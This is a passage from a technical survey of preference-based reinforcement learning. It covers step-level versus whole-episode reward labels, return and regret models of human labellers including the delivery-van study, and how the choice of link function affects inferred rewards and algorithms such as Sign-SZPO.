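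- States where this fails must be rare in the data. A new policy can visit them at most C_step times as often.
- Along an episode that avoids such states, the errors nearly cancel from one step to the next.

The remaining errors therefore resemble potential shaping with γ = 1. The mean squared total error under the new policy is at most of order H³C_step times the error on the data.

A developer can therefore fit step rewards to the totals in one half of a dataset, use them to label the steps in the other half, and run any algorithm that expects step rewards. With n episodes and totals between 0 and 1, the extra loss is at most of order √(H³C_step ln(N/δ)/n). Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound for BTL comparisons of two episodes from the same policy, with an extra factor of V e^(2V) if returns range from 0 to V. SE-POPO avoids such an exponential factor by replacing its opponent, which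 isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

These results also require that the true step reward is among the candidates and that C_step is small for every policy the learner might choose, not only for the best one. The chatbot example doesn't contradict them because it fails the second requirement. The ratio for the policy that always answers in verse grows as fast as the dataset, so the bound never shrinks. Jia and colleagues relax the second requirement for numerical totals by adding pessimism, so that only the best policy needs coverage.

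The requirement also explains why learning online can be so much harder. Chen and colleagues found two-step tasks in which learning from totals alone requires exponentially many episodes, because the learner has to find the rare informative actions. A dataset that covered every policy well would already contain those actions.

### The remaining cost of outcome labels

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much extra data is needed when step rewards are missing. Each episode comes with one noisy number whose average is the return, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Their pessimistic algorithm, OPAC, repeatedly picks step rewards and a value function that together fit the data but give the current policy a low value, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value. To get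 within ε of the best policy, it needs on the order of H⁴C_step/ε² episodes, where C_step refers only to the best policy. They prove that the H⁴/ε² dependence is unavoidable, even with two actions, deterministic transitions and C_step of at most 2.

A rough calculation shows where H⁴ comes from. If each label is either 0 or H and correct only on average, its noise is of order H. To lose no more than ε in total, the learner has to detect differences of about ε/H at each step, which takes about (H ÷ ε/H)² = H⁴/ε² labels. Rewards observed at every step have noise of order 1, so the same calculation gives H²/ε². For H = 20 steps and ε = 1, ignoring constant factors, the learner needs 160,000 episodes with whole-episode labels and 400 with rewards at every step.

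Ren and Xie extend OPAC to BTL comparisons by replacing the squared error with the logistic loss. The dependence on H and C_step stays the same, up to constants that depend on the preference model. Pessimism therefore also works with single-step coverage when the data are comparisons, under the same kind of assumption about Markov data.

They also show that learning can be much harder when the return is not a sum of per-step rewards. If an episode of H steps counts as a success only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H episodes, even when the data cover individual steps well. For example, if each action in a 20-step episode is picked at random from one right and one wrong option, only about one episode in a million succeeds, and the failed episodes give almost no information about which steps were wrong.

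Language models fall largely outside the favourable case. When each token is an action, the state contains all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C_step is then essentially the same as C_traj. They set out to inform the debate over checking a model's reasoning step by step, but their guarantee is strongest for tasks such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same state.

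Developers often label steps by having a policy μ finish the task several times from each step and averaging the outcomes. These averages estimate μ's Q-values, and Jia and colleagues prove that using Q-values as rewards can produce a bad policy. Suppose an agent can go left and collect 0.6, or go right, where a good move gives 1 and a bad move gives 0. Policy μ goes left, and would make the bad move if it went right. Both steps on the left route have a Q-value of 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Going right has a Q-value of 0, because μ would then make the bad move, and the good move has a Q-value of 1, for a total of 1. An agent trained to maximize the total goes left and gets 0.6 instead of 1.

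Subtracting each state's value under μ turns the Q-values into advantages, which add up to 0 on the left and −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 on the right. This gap of 0.4 equals the true difference in return. Using advantages as rewards preserves the best policy in general, because they equal the true reward plus potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states, with μ's values as the potentials.

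## Return or regret: the delivery-van experiment

The guarantees for fixed datasets assume that people compare episodes by their returns. Knox and colleagues tested this assumption on people who knew the true reward. The participants' choices were better explained by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best behaviour available.

### Segment regret

In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, two clips might both start four steps from the goal. In one, the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so a labeller who compares returns would choose at random. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would pick the first clip.

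The clips differ in what the agent can still achieve afterwards. Let V(s), the value of a state, be the highest expected return an agent can get from s onward, and let Q(s, a) be the highest it can get if it takes action a first. The regret of a step is V(s) − Q(s, a), the expected return that the action gives up. It is 0 for an optimal action and positive for any other. Segment regret is the sum over the steps of a clip, and the regret model uses it in place of return:

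P(τ1 preferred to τ2) = σ(regret(τ2) − regret(τ1)).

If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discount, the action at step t earns rₜ and leads to sₜ₊₁, so Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁). The regret of the step is then V(sₜ) − rₜ − V(sₜ₊₁). When we add up the steps, the values of all the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

regret(τ) = V(s₀) − G(τ) − V(s_end).

In the example, V(s₀) is −4. The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, and the one that retreats has −4 + 2 + 6 = 4. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance of being chosen.

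The two models can also favour opposite clips. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the impact. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash −50. The first clip has a return of 0 and the second −5, so the return model gives the first a 99.3% chance of being preferred. But the first clip has a regret of 50, because the best return still achievable fell from 0 to −50. The second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best possible outcome and the car is now safe.

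### When the two models agree

This disagreement arises because the clips stop early. After a complete episode there is nothing left to earn, so V(s_end) = 0. If both episodes also start in the same state and actions have certain outcomes, then

regret(τ2) − regret(τ1) = (V(s₀) − G(τ2)) − (V(s₀) − G(τ1)) = G(τ1) − G(τ2),

and the two models give exactly the same probabilities. Zhu and colleagues' analysis of whole episodes from a shared start would therefore need no change in a deterministic environment if people turned out to judge by regret. The same is true of two complete responses to one prompt.

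Different starting states alone can make the return and regret models disagree. Suppose one van starts near its destination, takes a detour and gets a return of 45 when 48 was possible. Another starts far away, drives optimally and gets 31. Under the return model, the first van is almost certain to be preferred, while the regret model gives the second a 95% chance.

### What regret labels determine

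Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of regret-based preferences always determines which policies are optimal. The theorem only requires that the labeller pick the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each equally often when the regrets are equal. It therefore covers labellers who never make mistakes as well as those who follow the logistic rule.

The proof uses the fact that regret has a known minimum of 0, which only segments made up entirely of optimal actions reach. No other segment is therefore preferred to them. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, because an agent can take that action and then continue optimally. The top-ranked segments therefore show exactly which actions are optimal in each state. Any candidate reward that reproduces the choice probabilities must rank the same segments highest, so it has the same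 optimal policies.

Regret labels avoid the earlier problems with gambles, added constants and unknown discounts, each of which can leave the best policy undetermined when people compare clips by return. But the theorem covers only policies, not rewards. Someone who judges by regret is indifferent between winning and losing the same bet, so we can't learn from their labels how much better it is to win. Regret depends on the reward only through V and Q, so Skalse and colleagues' warning about such data applies. If the transition probabilities change, the labels leave the reward essentially unconstrained.

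### The human study

Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the episode. Other moves cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin in a cell gave back $1, and a roadblock cost another $1. The workers drove the van on practice maps, then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

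Because the workers had learned the reward, the researchers could calculate each clip's return and regret and check which of the two the workers' choices followed. When the reward is unknown, a poor fit may come from the wrong reward or the wrong model of the labeller.

Of the 143 workers, 58 did poorly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. The table shows how well each model predicted answers not used to fit it. The weights show how much the start value, the return and the end value count toward a clip's score.

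| Model | Start value | Return | End value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Weights fitted to the answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Neither model predicts individual answers well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for the return model and 50% for guessing. Part of the reason is that workers could answer "same", and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs on which return and regret disagree, so the gap between the models would probably be smaller for ordinary clips.

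The evidence that people look beyond the return is nevertheless strong. Among pairs with the same difference in return, workers tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects. Judging by the fitted weights, they counted the end state almost as much as the money earned in the clip. They gave the start state only about half the weight that regret requires, so they only partly allowed for a van that began in a bad position. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the fits.

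The workers' training may have influenced these results. They had learned that the aim was to maximise the van's profit, which may have encouraged them to think about what happens after the clip. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had told their contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen.

### Policies learned from the answers

To compare the two models' policies, Knox and colleagues divided the human answers into equal parts and fitted a reward to each part. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, where 1 is optimal and 0 matches random driving. With about 180 or more answers per part, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 answers per part, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

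The return model did this well only because the data included clips with early endings. Without them, its policy was worse than random driving, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999. The researchers had collected these clips in a second round of labelling, which supplied about a fifth of the final dataset and was meant solely to improve the return model.

They also tried the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same rules, where the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

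On 100 random maps, each model learned from simulated labels generated by its own rule. This tests how the model performs when the labeller follows it exactly.

| Number of preferences | Near-optimal maps, regret | Near-optimal maps, return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

These clips were three steps long. In a separate test with 20-step clips and noiseless labels, the two models performed about equally well. Regret labels led to near-optimal policies in all the grids with safe and risky cells, including those where return labels had failed.

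A wrong assumption about how the labels were generated hurt the regret model more than the return model. A learner that assumed regret did worse on return labels than a learner that assumed return did on regret labels. This weakness would matter if people's preferences followed return, but the delivery data suggest that they don't.

### The cost of computing regret

Under the return model, comparing a candidate reward with a label only requires adding up a few rewards. The regret model requires V and Q, which depend on the optimal policy for that candidate, so in principle the learner has to solve the whole task again every time it adjusts the reward.

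Knox and colleagues approximated the solution with a library of 70 policies. For each policy and starting point, they calculated in advance how much of each type of reward it would collect. For example, a policy that makes 12 ordinary moves, picks up one coin and reaches the destination is worth −12 + 1 + 50 = 39. If a candidate reward doubles the penalty for a move, the policy is worth 27, and the researchers don't need to run a new simulation. They then used the best policies in the library in place of the optimal one. To keep the test fair, they removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward.

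Even with this shortcut, training was slower than with the return model, and the loss sometimes spiked. The reward had only six features, and it is unclear how to choose a suitable library for a complex robot. *Contrastive Preference Learning*, a 2023 paper by Hejna and colleagues, avoids these calculations by learning a policy directly from regret-based preferences, but this leaves the developer without a separate reward function to inspect.

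### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery task to make this difficult, and the regret model still did better than the return model. But developers often want an AI system because people don't know the best way to do something.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show how a labeller's mistaken belief can lead a learner to infer the wrong reward. In their example, a robot is looking for treasure that lies to its right. One labeller wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers a step to the left. A learner that assumes preferences reflect regret, and has a correct model of the grid, in which the left side is a dead end, will infer a large reward on the left.

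They propose that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return,

G(τ) + B(s_end),

where B(s) is the labeller's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward still to come. The learner fits r and B together. In the treasure example, it can explain the choice by a high B at the left edge, without inventing a reward there. Likewise, a chess player may prefer clips that capture the opponent's queen only because this usually helps to win. The value of the capture then belongs in B, and r can consist of winning alone.

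Clips that end in the same state are especially useful for separating r from B, because B cancels and any remaining preference must come from r. Marklund and Van Roy also proved a more general result. It assumes that some reward function expresses the labeller's preferences between possible futures, that the labeller prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it, and that the clip has no lasting effect on this imagined future. Some pair of r and B then reproduces all the preferences between clips, and in every such pair, r correctly expresses what the labeller wants.

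The researchers tested the method on two simulated labellers who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for a table of 25 rewards and 25 beliefs, although they had made the problem harder by leaving out clips that end in the same state. Learning was faster when all the clips had a common end state.

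The bootstrapped model still works if people compare returns, since the learner can set B to 0 everywhere. A learner that assumes people compare returns cannot adjust for people who look ahead, so it will generally infer the wrong reward from them.

How well the model describes real people is less clear. With correct beliefs, the model would give the start value a weight of 0 and the end value a weight of 1. The start weight in the delivery data is −0.53, about halfway between 0 and the regret model's −1. Knox and colleagues tried a version with correct values on their human data, and its policies were no better than the regret model's.

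As further evidence that people look ahead, Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues, whose reward networks seemed to reward behaviour that usually leads to reward later. But Christiano and colleagues suggested this to explain a result with synthetic labels. A program generated those labels from partial returns alone, so any anticipation in the learned rewards must have come from fitting the networks.

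### Predicting the policy on the screen

In *SP3O* (August 2026), Assmus, Zhang and Ying also object that people may not know the optimal policy. They assume that the labeller adds an estimate of the future reward from continuing with the policy shown in the clip. If a van has been driving in circles and happens to end the clip facing its destination, its optimal value is high, but a viewer may reasonably expect it to keep circling.

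The labeller's estimate may be wrong by up to ν. Longer clips reduce the influence of this error, because the model discounts the future that comes after the clip. But if people watch a fixed number of steps N, longer clips also mean fewer clips. For clips of L steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) √(L ln(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν.

The first term grows with L and the second shrinks, so an intermediate length is best. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best length increased with N, as the formula predicts.

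Their training algorithm, also called SP3O, doesn't use a reward function. It converts choice frequencies into log-odds and uses them to adjust the policy directly, so it never has to divide a clip's score among its steps. On three simulated robots, it beat methods that compare whole episodes when the episodes were long and the clip length was well chosen.

These experiments don't test whether people judge clips this way. The labeller was simulated, and its estimates came from what happened in the rest of each run. It also gave 50 answers for each pair. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step clips, one training run would use about 4.5 million answers. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to get, for example from another AI system. In their language-model experiment, a program scored sentences for toxicity one at a time, so the labels included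 no estimate of the future.

### Teaching people to follow a model

Another approach is to change how people answer so that their choices fit the learner's assumptions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tried this with the delivery van. The table shows the share of answers that agreed with each model, first in a control group and then in a group that the researchers steered toward that model.

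| Method | Agreement with return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the return or regret of each clip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to calculate it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, followed by a new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first method is only a proof of concept, because it requires the true reward. The others could work in practice, but they were tested with only nine or ten people per group. Training in regret didn't carry over to the new task, which involved a spaceship and different rewards. Perhaps those participants were tired; they reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in return.

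In every control group, people's preferences matched regret more often than return. After training, people also seemed to find regret more natural than return. On a scale from 1 to 7, those trained to use return in the delivery task rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained to use regret rated theirs at 6.3.

In every experiment except the first, both clips in a pair started in the same place, so the start value cancelled and the researchers taught "regret" as the money earned so far plus the most the van could still earn. These results therefore support regret and bootstrapped return with correct beliefs equally well.

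### Decisions and luck

The delivery task had no element of chance, so it can't show whether people judge a decision or its outcome. Suppose a van can drive to its destination by road, which is worth 45, or enter a tunnel that leads to one of two exits with equal probability. One exit is worth 49 and the other 37, for an average of 43, so entering the tunnel is a mistake with a regret of 2. But if the van comes out at the better exit, its prospects have improved by 4. When comparing a clip of this lucky trip with one of the van staying on the road, a labeller who judges decisions would choose the road 88% of the time, while one who judges by the change in prospects would choose the tunnel 98% of the time.

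Knox and colleagues define regret so that luck doesn't count, but they suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this on a map with random tunnels. One group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage judgments by regret. Another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither question significantly increased agreement with its intended model, but the second had the unintended effect of significantly increasing agreement with regret.

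It is therefore still unclear which rule people follow when luck matters, and how to get them to follow a particular one. If researchers could choose the rule, they might ask people to compare outcomes, to learn that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and also to compare decisions, to learn whether the ticket was worth buying.

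## What changes when the link function changes

A learner needs a link function to infer the difference in return or regret between two clips from how often people choose each one. The BTL model assumes a logistic link. Other links can fit the same choices equally well, and they sometimes lead to a different best policy.

### Four link functions

Suppose a labeller's impression of each episode is its return plus random noise. The link at a gap of x is the probability that the difference between the two noise terms is below x. A logistic distribution for this difference gives the BTL model, a normal distribution gives the probit link, which is Thurstone's model, and a uniform distribution gives the linear link. Without noise, the labeller always picks the episode with the higher return, and the link is a step function. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows the difference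 to have any distribution.

| Link | Chance that τ1 wins at a gap of x | Gap inferred from a share p | Chance of an upset at a large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | ln(p/(1 − p)) | about e^(−x) |
| Probit | Φ(x), the area under the normal curve below x | Φ⁻¹(p) | about e^(−x²/2)/(2.5x) |
| Linear | ½ + x, kept between 0 and 1 | p − ½, if p is not 0 or 1 | 0 from x = ½ onward |
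| Step | 1 if x > 0, ½ if x = 0, 0 if x < 0 | only its sign | 0 |

Under the logistic and probit links, every share of wins between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one gap in reward between two episodes, so a learner with enough answers can measure any gap. Under the linear link, it can measure only gaps small enough that the lower-reward episode sometimes wins. Under the step link, it can learn only which episodes have higher rewards, not the size of the gaps.

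Luce found that the logistic and probit models make nearly identical predictions for pairs. With their scales matched, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. But when the choice probability is near 0 or 1, one percentage point can correspond to a large difference in return. The next table gives each difference in return as a multiple of the difference at which 75% of people choose the better episode.

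| Share choosing the better episode | Logistic | Probit | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 | 1.96 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 | 2.00 |

Up to a scale factor, the logistic, probit and linear links give nearly the same reward gap between two closely matched trajectories. The results differ more when one trajectory wins almost every comparison, because the inferred gap then depends on how quickly upsets become rare under each link. When the preferred trajectory's share of wins rises from 99% to 99.9%, the inferred gap grows by half under the logistic link, by a third under the probit and by 2% under the linear.

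### One set of answers, two best policies

Suppose episode a beats b 99% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. An agent can either produce b for certain or take a gamble that gives a with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3. The gamble has the higher expected return if the gap in return between a and b is more than twice the gap between b and c.

| Link | Gap between a and b | Gap between b and c | Ratio | Chance of a at which the gamble equals b |
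|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.60 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 32.4% |
| Probit | 2.33 | 1.28 | 1.82 | 35.5% |
| Linear | 0.49 | 0.40 | 1.23 | 44.9% |

The agent should therefore gamble if the link is logistic and choose b if it is probit or linear. Rescaling the rewards would not remove this disagreement, because it leaves the ratios unchanged. More answers about these two pairs would not remove it either, because the shares in the table are already assumed to be exact.

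Other links would change the ratio much more. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, mention the Cauchy link, which corresponds to noise with occasional very large errors. With it, a 99% share implies a gap about 10.3 times as large as a 90% share does, and the gamble is worth taking even if the chance of a is only 9%.

Without the gamble, the agent could simply choose a, whatever the link.

### Testing the link with a third comparison

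Comparing trajectories a and c can test the link function, because the reward gap between them must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. Suppose a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time. The logistic link gives each of these pairs a gap of 1.39, for a total of 2.77, and predicts that a beats c 94.1% of the time. The probit link gives each pair a gap of 0.84, for a total of 1.68, and predicts 95.4%. The linear link predicts that a always beats c.

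The linear link is easy to rule out. If a's true probability of beating c is 94.1%, 50 comparisons of the two have a 95% chance of including at least one win for c.

Distinguishing the logistic link from the probit takes far more answers. A test that wrongly rejects the logistic link 5% of the time and detects a probit link 80% of the time would need about 2,500 comparisons of a with c if both 80% shares were known exactly. But the analyst has to estimate those shares too, and errors in them change the predictions, so the test needs about 4,400 answers for each of the three pairs, or about 13,000 in total.

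Agreement with the logistic prediction doesn't prove that the link is logistic. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a beats b 70% of the time, b beats c 80% of the time and a beats c 90.3% of the time. The logistic link fits all three shares with a reward gap of 0.847 between a and b and 1.386 between b and c. A bent line with a slope of 1 up to a gap of 0.3 and about half that slope beyond it also fits them, but with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3.

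Now let a gamble give a with probability 0.61 and c with probability 0.39. Compared with a certain b, it loses 0.024 on average under the logistic link and gains 0.005 under the bent line. Even perfect knowledge of all three shares therefore doesn't determine the best policy. (Wang and colleagues' printed example has the two probabilities the wrong way round, which makes b the better choice under both links.)

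With more items, an analyst can test many such predictions at once. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test for any chosen link that meets some smoothness conditions. It uses half of the answers to fit a score for each item, then compares the shares that these scores predict with the shares in the other half. It subtracts the part of the squared difference that chance alone would produce and rejects the model if the remainder is too large.

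When every pair among n items has k comparisons, the smallest average deviation that the test can reliably detect shrinks as 1/√(nk). Makur and Singh proved that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The theory assumes that no share is too close to 0 or 1, where the links differ most.

Makur and Singh applied the test to a public chatbot leaderboard, in which people compare the answers of two language models. They started with the five models that had the most comparisons and gradually added others, for a total of 21. They repeated the test with different random splits of the data. For small groups, the test statistic exceeded the rejection threshold in only about 10% of the splits, under both the logistic and the probit link. With 21 models, it did so in about 60%.

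This result doesn't show that another link would fit better. The test recorded which chatbot's answer appeared first, so a tendency to favor the first answer would also count as a deviation, and some patterns of preference don't fit any reward, whichever link is used.

The test needs several answers about the same pair, so analysts can't use it on most datasets for training reward models, where each response usually appears only once.

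### When the link is known only to be increasing

Suppose the analyst knows only that the link is increasing, treats the two episodes symmetrically, and is the same for every pair. If a beats b 99% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, the reward gap between a and b must be larger than the gap between b and c. Under any such link, a gamble that yields a with probability at least one half and c otherwise therefore has a higher expected reward than b. If the probability of a is below one half, whether the gamble is better than b depends on how much larger the first gap is.

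Equal shares also imply equal gaps in return, whatever the link function. In the example with two shares of 80%, the gap between a and c is therefore twice the gap between a and b, and the share of people who prefer a to c gives the link function's value at twice the original gap. By finding more evenly spaced episodes, an analyst can find its value at other multiples of that gap. Wang and colleagues' example has no equal shares, so it can't be used this way.

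The same idea can settle whether to take the gamble with shares of 99% and 90%. If an episode d beats b 90% of the time, and an episode e beats d 90% of the time, the gap between e and b is twice the gap between b and c. The agent should gamble if people prefer a to e more than half the time. They would do so 55% of the time under the logistic link, 41% under the probit and 19% under the linear. If suitable episodes exist and their shares are accurate, a few hundred comparisons of a with e are enough to distinguish 55% from 41%.

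Kallus proves a general version of this result. Suppose two sets of rewards both explain all the choice probabilities, each with its own increasing link. Some increasing function m must then convert the gaps in one set into the gaps in the other. Gaps add up along a chain, so m must satisfy

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If the data contain chains that combine every possible gap u with every sufficiently small gap v, the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are lines through the origin. The comparisons then determine all differences in reward up to scale. A finite dataset can only approximate this condition.

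Kallus uses the result to train language models without assuming a link. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed distance of the reference model. Under this limit, rescaling the rewards doesn't change the best policy, so the method doesn't need the scale. As in DPO, the policy's probabilities imply a difference in reward between any two responses. One of Kallus's methods alternates between adjusting the policy and fitting an increasing curve that relates these differences to the labels. Another estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar implied differences.

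In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus varied the link through a parameter s. At s = 0 the link was logistic, and a reward gap of 0.5 gave the better response an 88% chance of winning. At s = 1.5 the link was almost flat for small gaps, so the same gap gave it a 51% chance. DPO did well at s = 0 but got worse as s grew. The method that averages labels did best throughout. A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern, though the methods that estimate the link were less stable than in the simulations.

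All of this requires the same link function for every pair. Some pairs may be easier to compare than others, for instance because the clips are shorter. A 99% share could then mean that the comparison was easy rather than that the gap was large. Kallus shows that if the analyst assumes only that the better response wins more than half the time, the labels generally don't determine rewards up to scale. The gamble with equal chances of a and c could then be better or worse than b.

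### Sign-SZPO: learning from the majority vote

Sign-SZPO trains a policy without estimating either the rewards or the link. It asks only whether a small random change makes the policy better or worse. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction v and move the policy's parameters θ a short distance μ along it, to θ + μv.
2. Run the old and the changed policy to produce N pairs of batches, with D episodes in each batch.
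3. Ask a labeller which batch in each pair is better.
4. If the changed policy wins most of the votes, move θ in the direction v. Otherwise, move it in the opposite direction.

The size of the majority makes no difference, so a vote of 51 to 50 has the same effect as a vote of 101 to 0. If the votes are right and the change is small, each step has a component that points uphill. Most of the step is random, but over many updates the random parts tend to cancel.

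Zhang and Ying compare this with their earlier algorithm ZPG, which also tries random changes. ZPG applies the inverse of an assumed link function to the share of votes to estimate the difference in return, then takes a step proportional to that difference. If the assumed link is wrong, the step is usually in the right direction but the wrong size.

The theory assumes that the probability of preferring a batch depends on the difference between the two batches' average returns, through a link function F. F must be smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero. The policy's expected return must also change smoothly with its parameters. The return does not have to be a sum of step rewards.

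After T updates, the expected size of the gradient at a randomly chosen earlier policy is then at most of order

√d [√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) N^(1/4)) + √ε_D],

ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of policy parameters and H is the length of an episode. A gradient of zero means that no small change improves the policy to first order. It doesn't mean that the policy is the best one, since it could be a local optimum.

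The first term shrinks with more updates. The second comes from errors in the vote, and halving it takes 16 times as many pairs of batches. The distance μ must be small enough that the change still shows which direction improves the policy, but large enough that the labeller can tell the two policies apart.

### When the majority prefers the worse policy

The last term, √ε_D, doesn't shrink with more updates or more votes. It arises because the policy with the higher expected return may lose most comparisons. In Zhang and Ying's example, policy π0 always returns 1. Policy π1 returns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise returns 5 with probability 1/5 and 0 with probability 4/5. The expected return of π1 is 1 + ε, so it is the better policy.

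A noiseless labeller who compares one episode from each policy prefers π1's episode with probability 0.2 + 0.8ε, which is more than one half only if ε is more than 0.375. With a logistic labeller, the threshold falls to 0.277. With a linear link that never reaches 0 or 1, the average share of comparisons a policy wins depends only on the difference in expected return, so the better policy always wins the majority.

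Sign-SZPO can therefore be run without knowing the link, but the link still affects whether it works. Having more people judge the same two episodes can even make matters worse. If each person prefers the better episode 55% of the time, a majority of 101 people prefers it about 84% of the time, so the group behaves more like a noiseless labeller. In the example with ε = 0.2, a single logistic labeller prefers π1 48% of the time, and a noiseless one only 36%.

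Larger batches reduce this problem, because a batch's average return gets closer to the policy's expected return. When ε is 0, the two policies are equally good, but a noiseless labeller prefers π1 in only 20% of comparisons between single episodes. With batches of five, the figure is 47%, counting ties as half. Zhang and Ying prove that ε_D is at most of order H/√D, again ignoring logarithms. But labellers would have to judge the average quality of many episodes, which Zhang and Ying acknowledge people may not do accurately.

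### A linear labeller and logistic learners

Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The labels followed a logistic link in one condition and a linear link in the other. Three of the four comparison methods (online DPO, ZPG, and a reward model followed by ordinary reinforcement learning) assumed a logistic link in both conditions. The fourth, an evolution strategy, keeps whichever of two policies wins the vote and needs no link.

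Each method started from a policy that imitated an expert. The table gives the average return of the final policy over 50 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic labels | HalfCheetah, linear labels | Hopper, logistic labels | Hopper, linear labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
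| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO with logistic labels. Switching to linear labels lowered ZPG's score by 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each and came first. Sign-SZPO's lead over ZPG is clear on HalfCheetah, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly on Hopper.

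The wrong link may not explain all of ZPG's loss. The evolution strategy uses no link, yet it lost 415 points on Hopper. The linear labellers were also less sensitive to small differences, because their link's slope at zero was a third lower on HalfCheetah and a fifth lower on Hopper. Running ZPG with the correct linear link would have separated the effect of the wrong link from that of the less sensitive labellers, but Zhang and Ying don't report such a run.

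The reward model's low scores aren't good evidence about the link function, since it also did badly with logistic labels. Zhang and Ying trained it only on episodes from the initial policy. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting all the labels at the start hurt their method more than any other change they tested.

The experiments used a single pair of episodes per update, far fewer than the theory requires. Zhang and Ying think this was enough because the robots' movements involve little randomness. However, 101 simulated labellers judged each pair, so a run of 1,000 updates used about 100,000 judgements. The methods that need a link function could use the exact share of votes, whereas Sign-SZPO used only the majority.

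In a grid world with random movements, Sign-SZPO again did about as well as the best competing methods with logistic labels. With linear labels, ZPG reached a similar final return but learned more slowly.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a language-model developer often doesn't need the BTL model, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. If the learned reward is an increasing function of the true one, a developer who generates ten answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose the same answer with either reward.

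Order consistency also allows a simpler training method. A developer can label each response as a winner or a loser and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label, instead of fitting differences between pairs. The classifier's score can then replace the reward. This works if all the responses are compared with a similar range of other responses, because a better response then wins more often.

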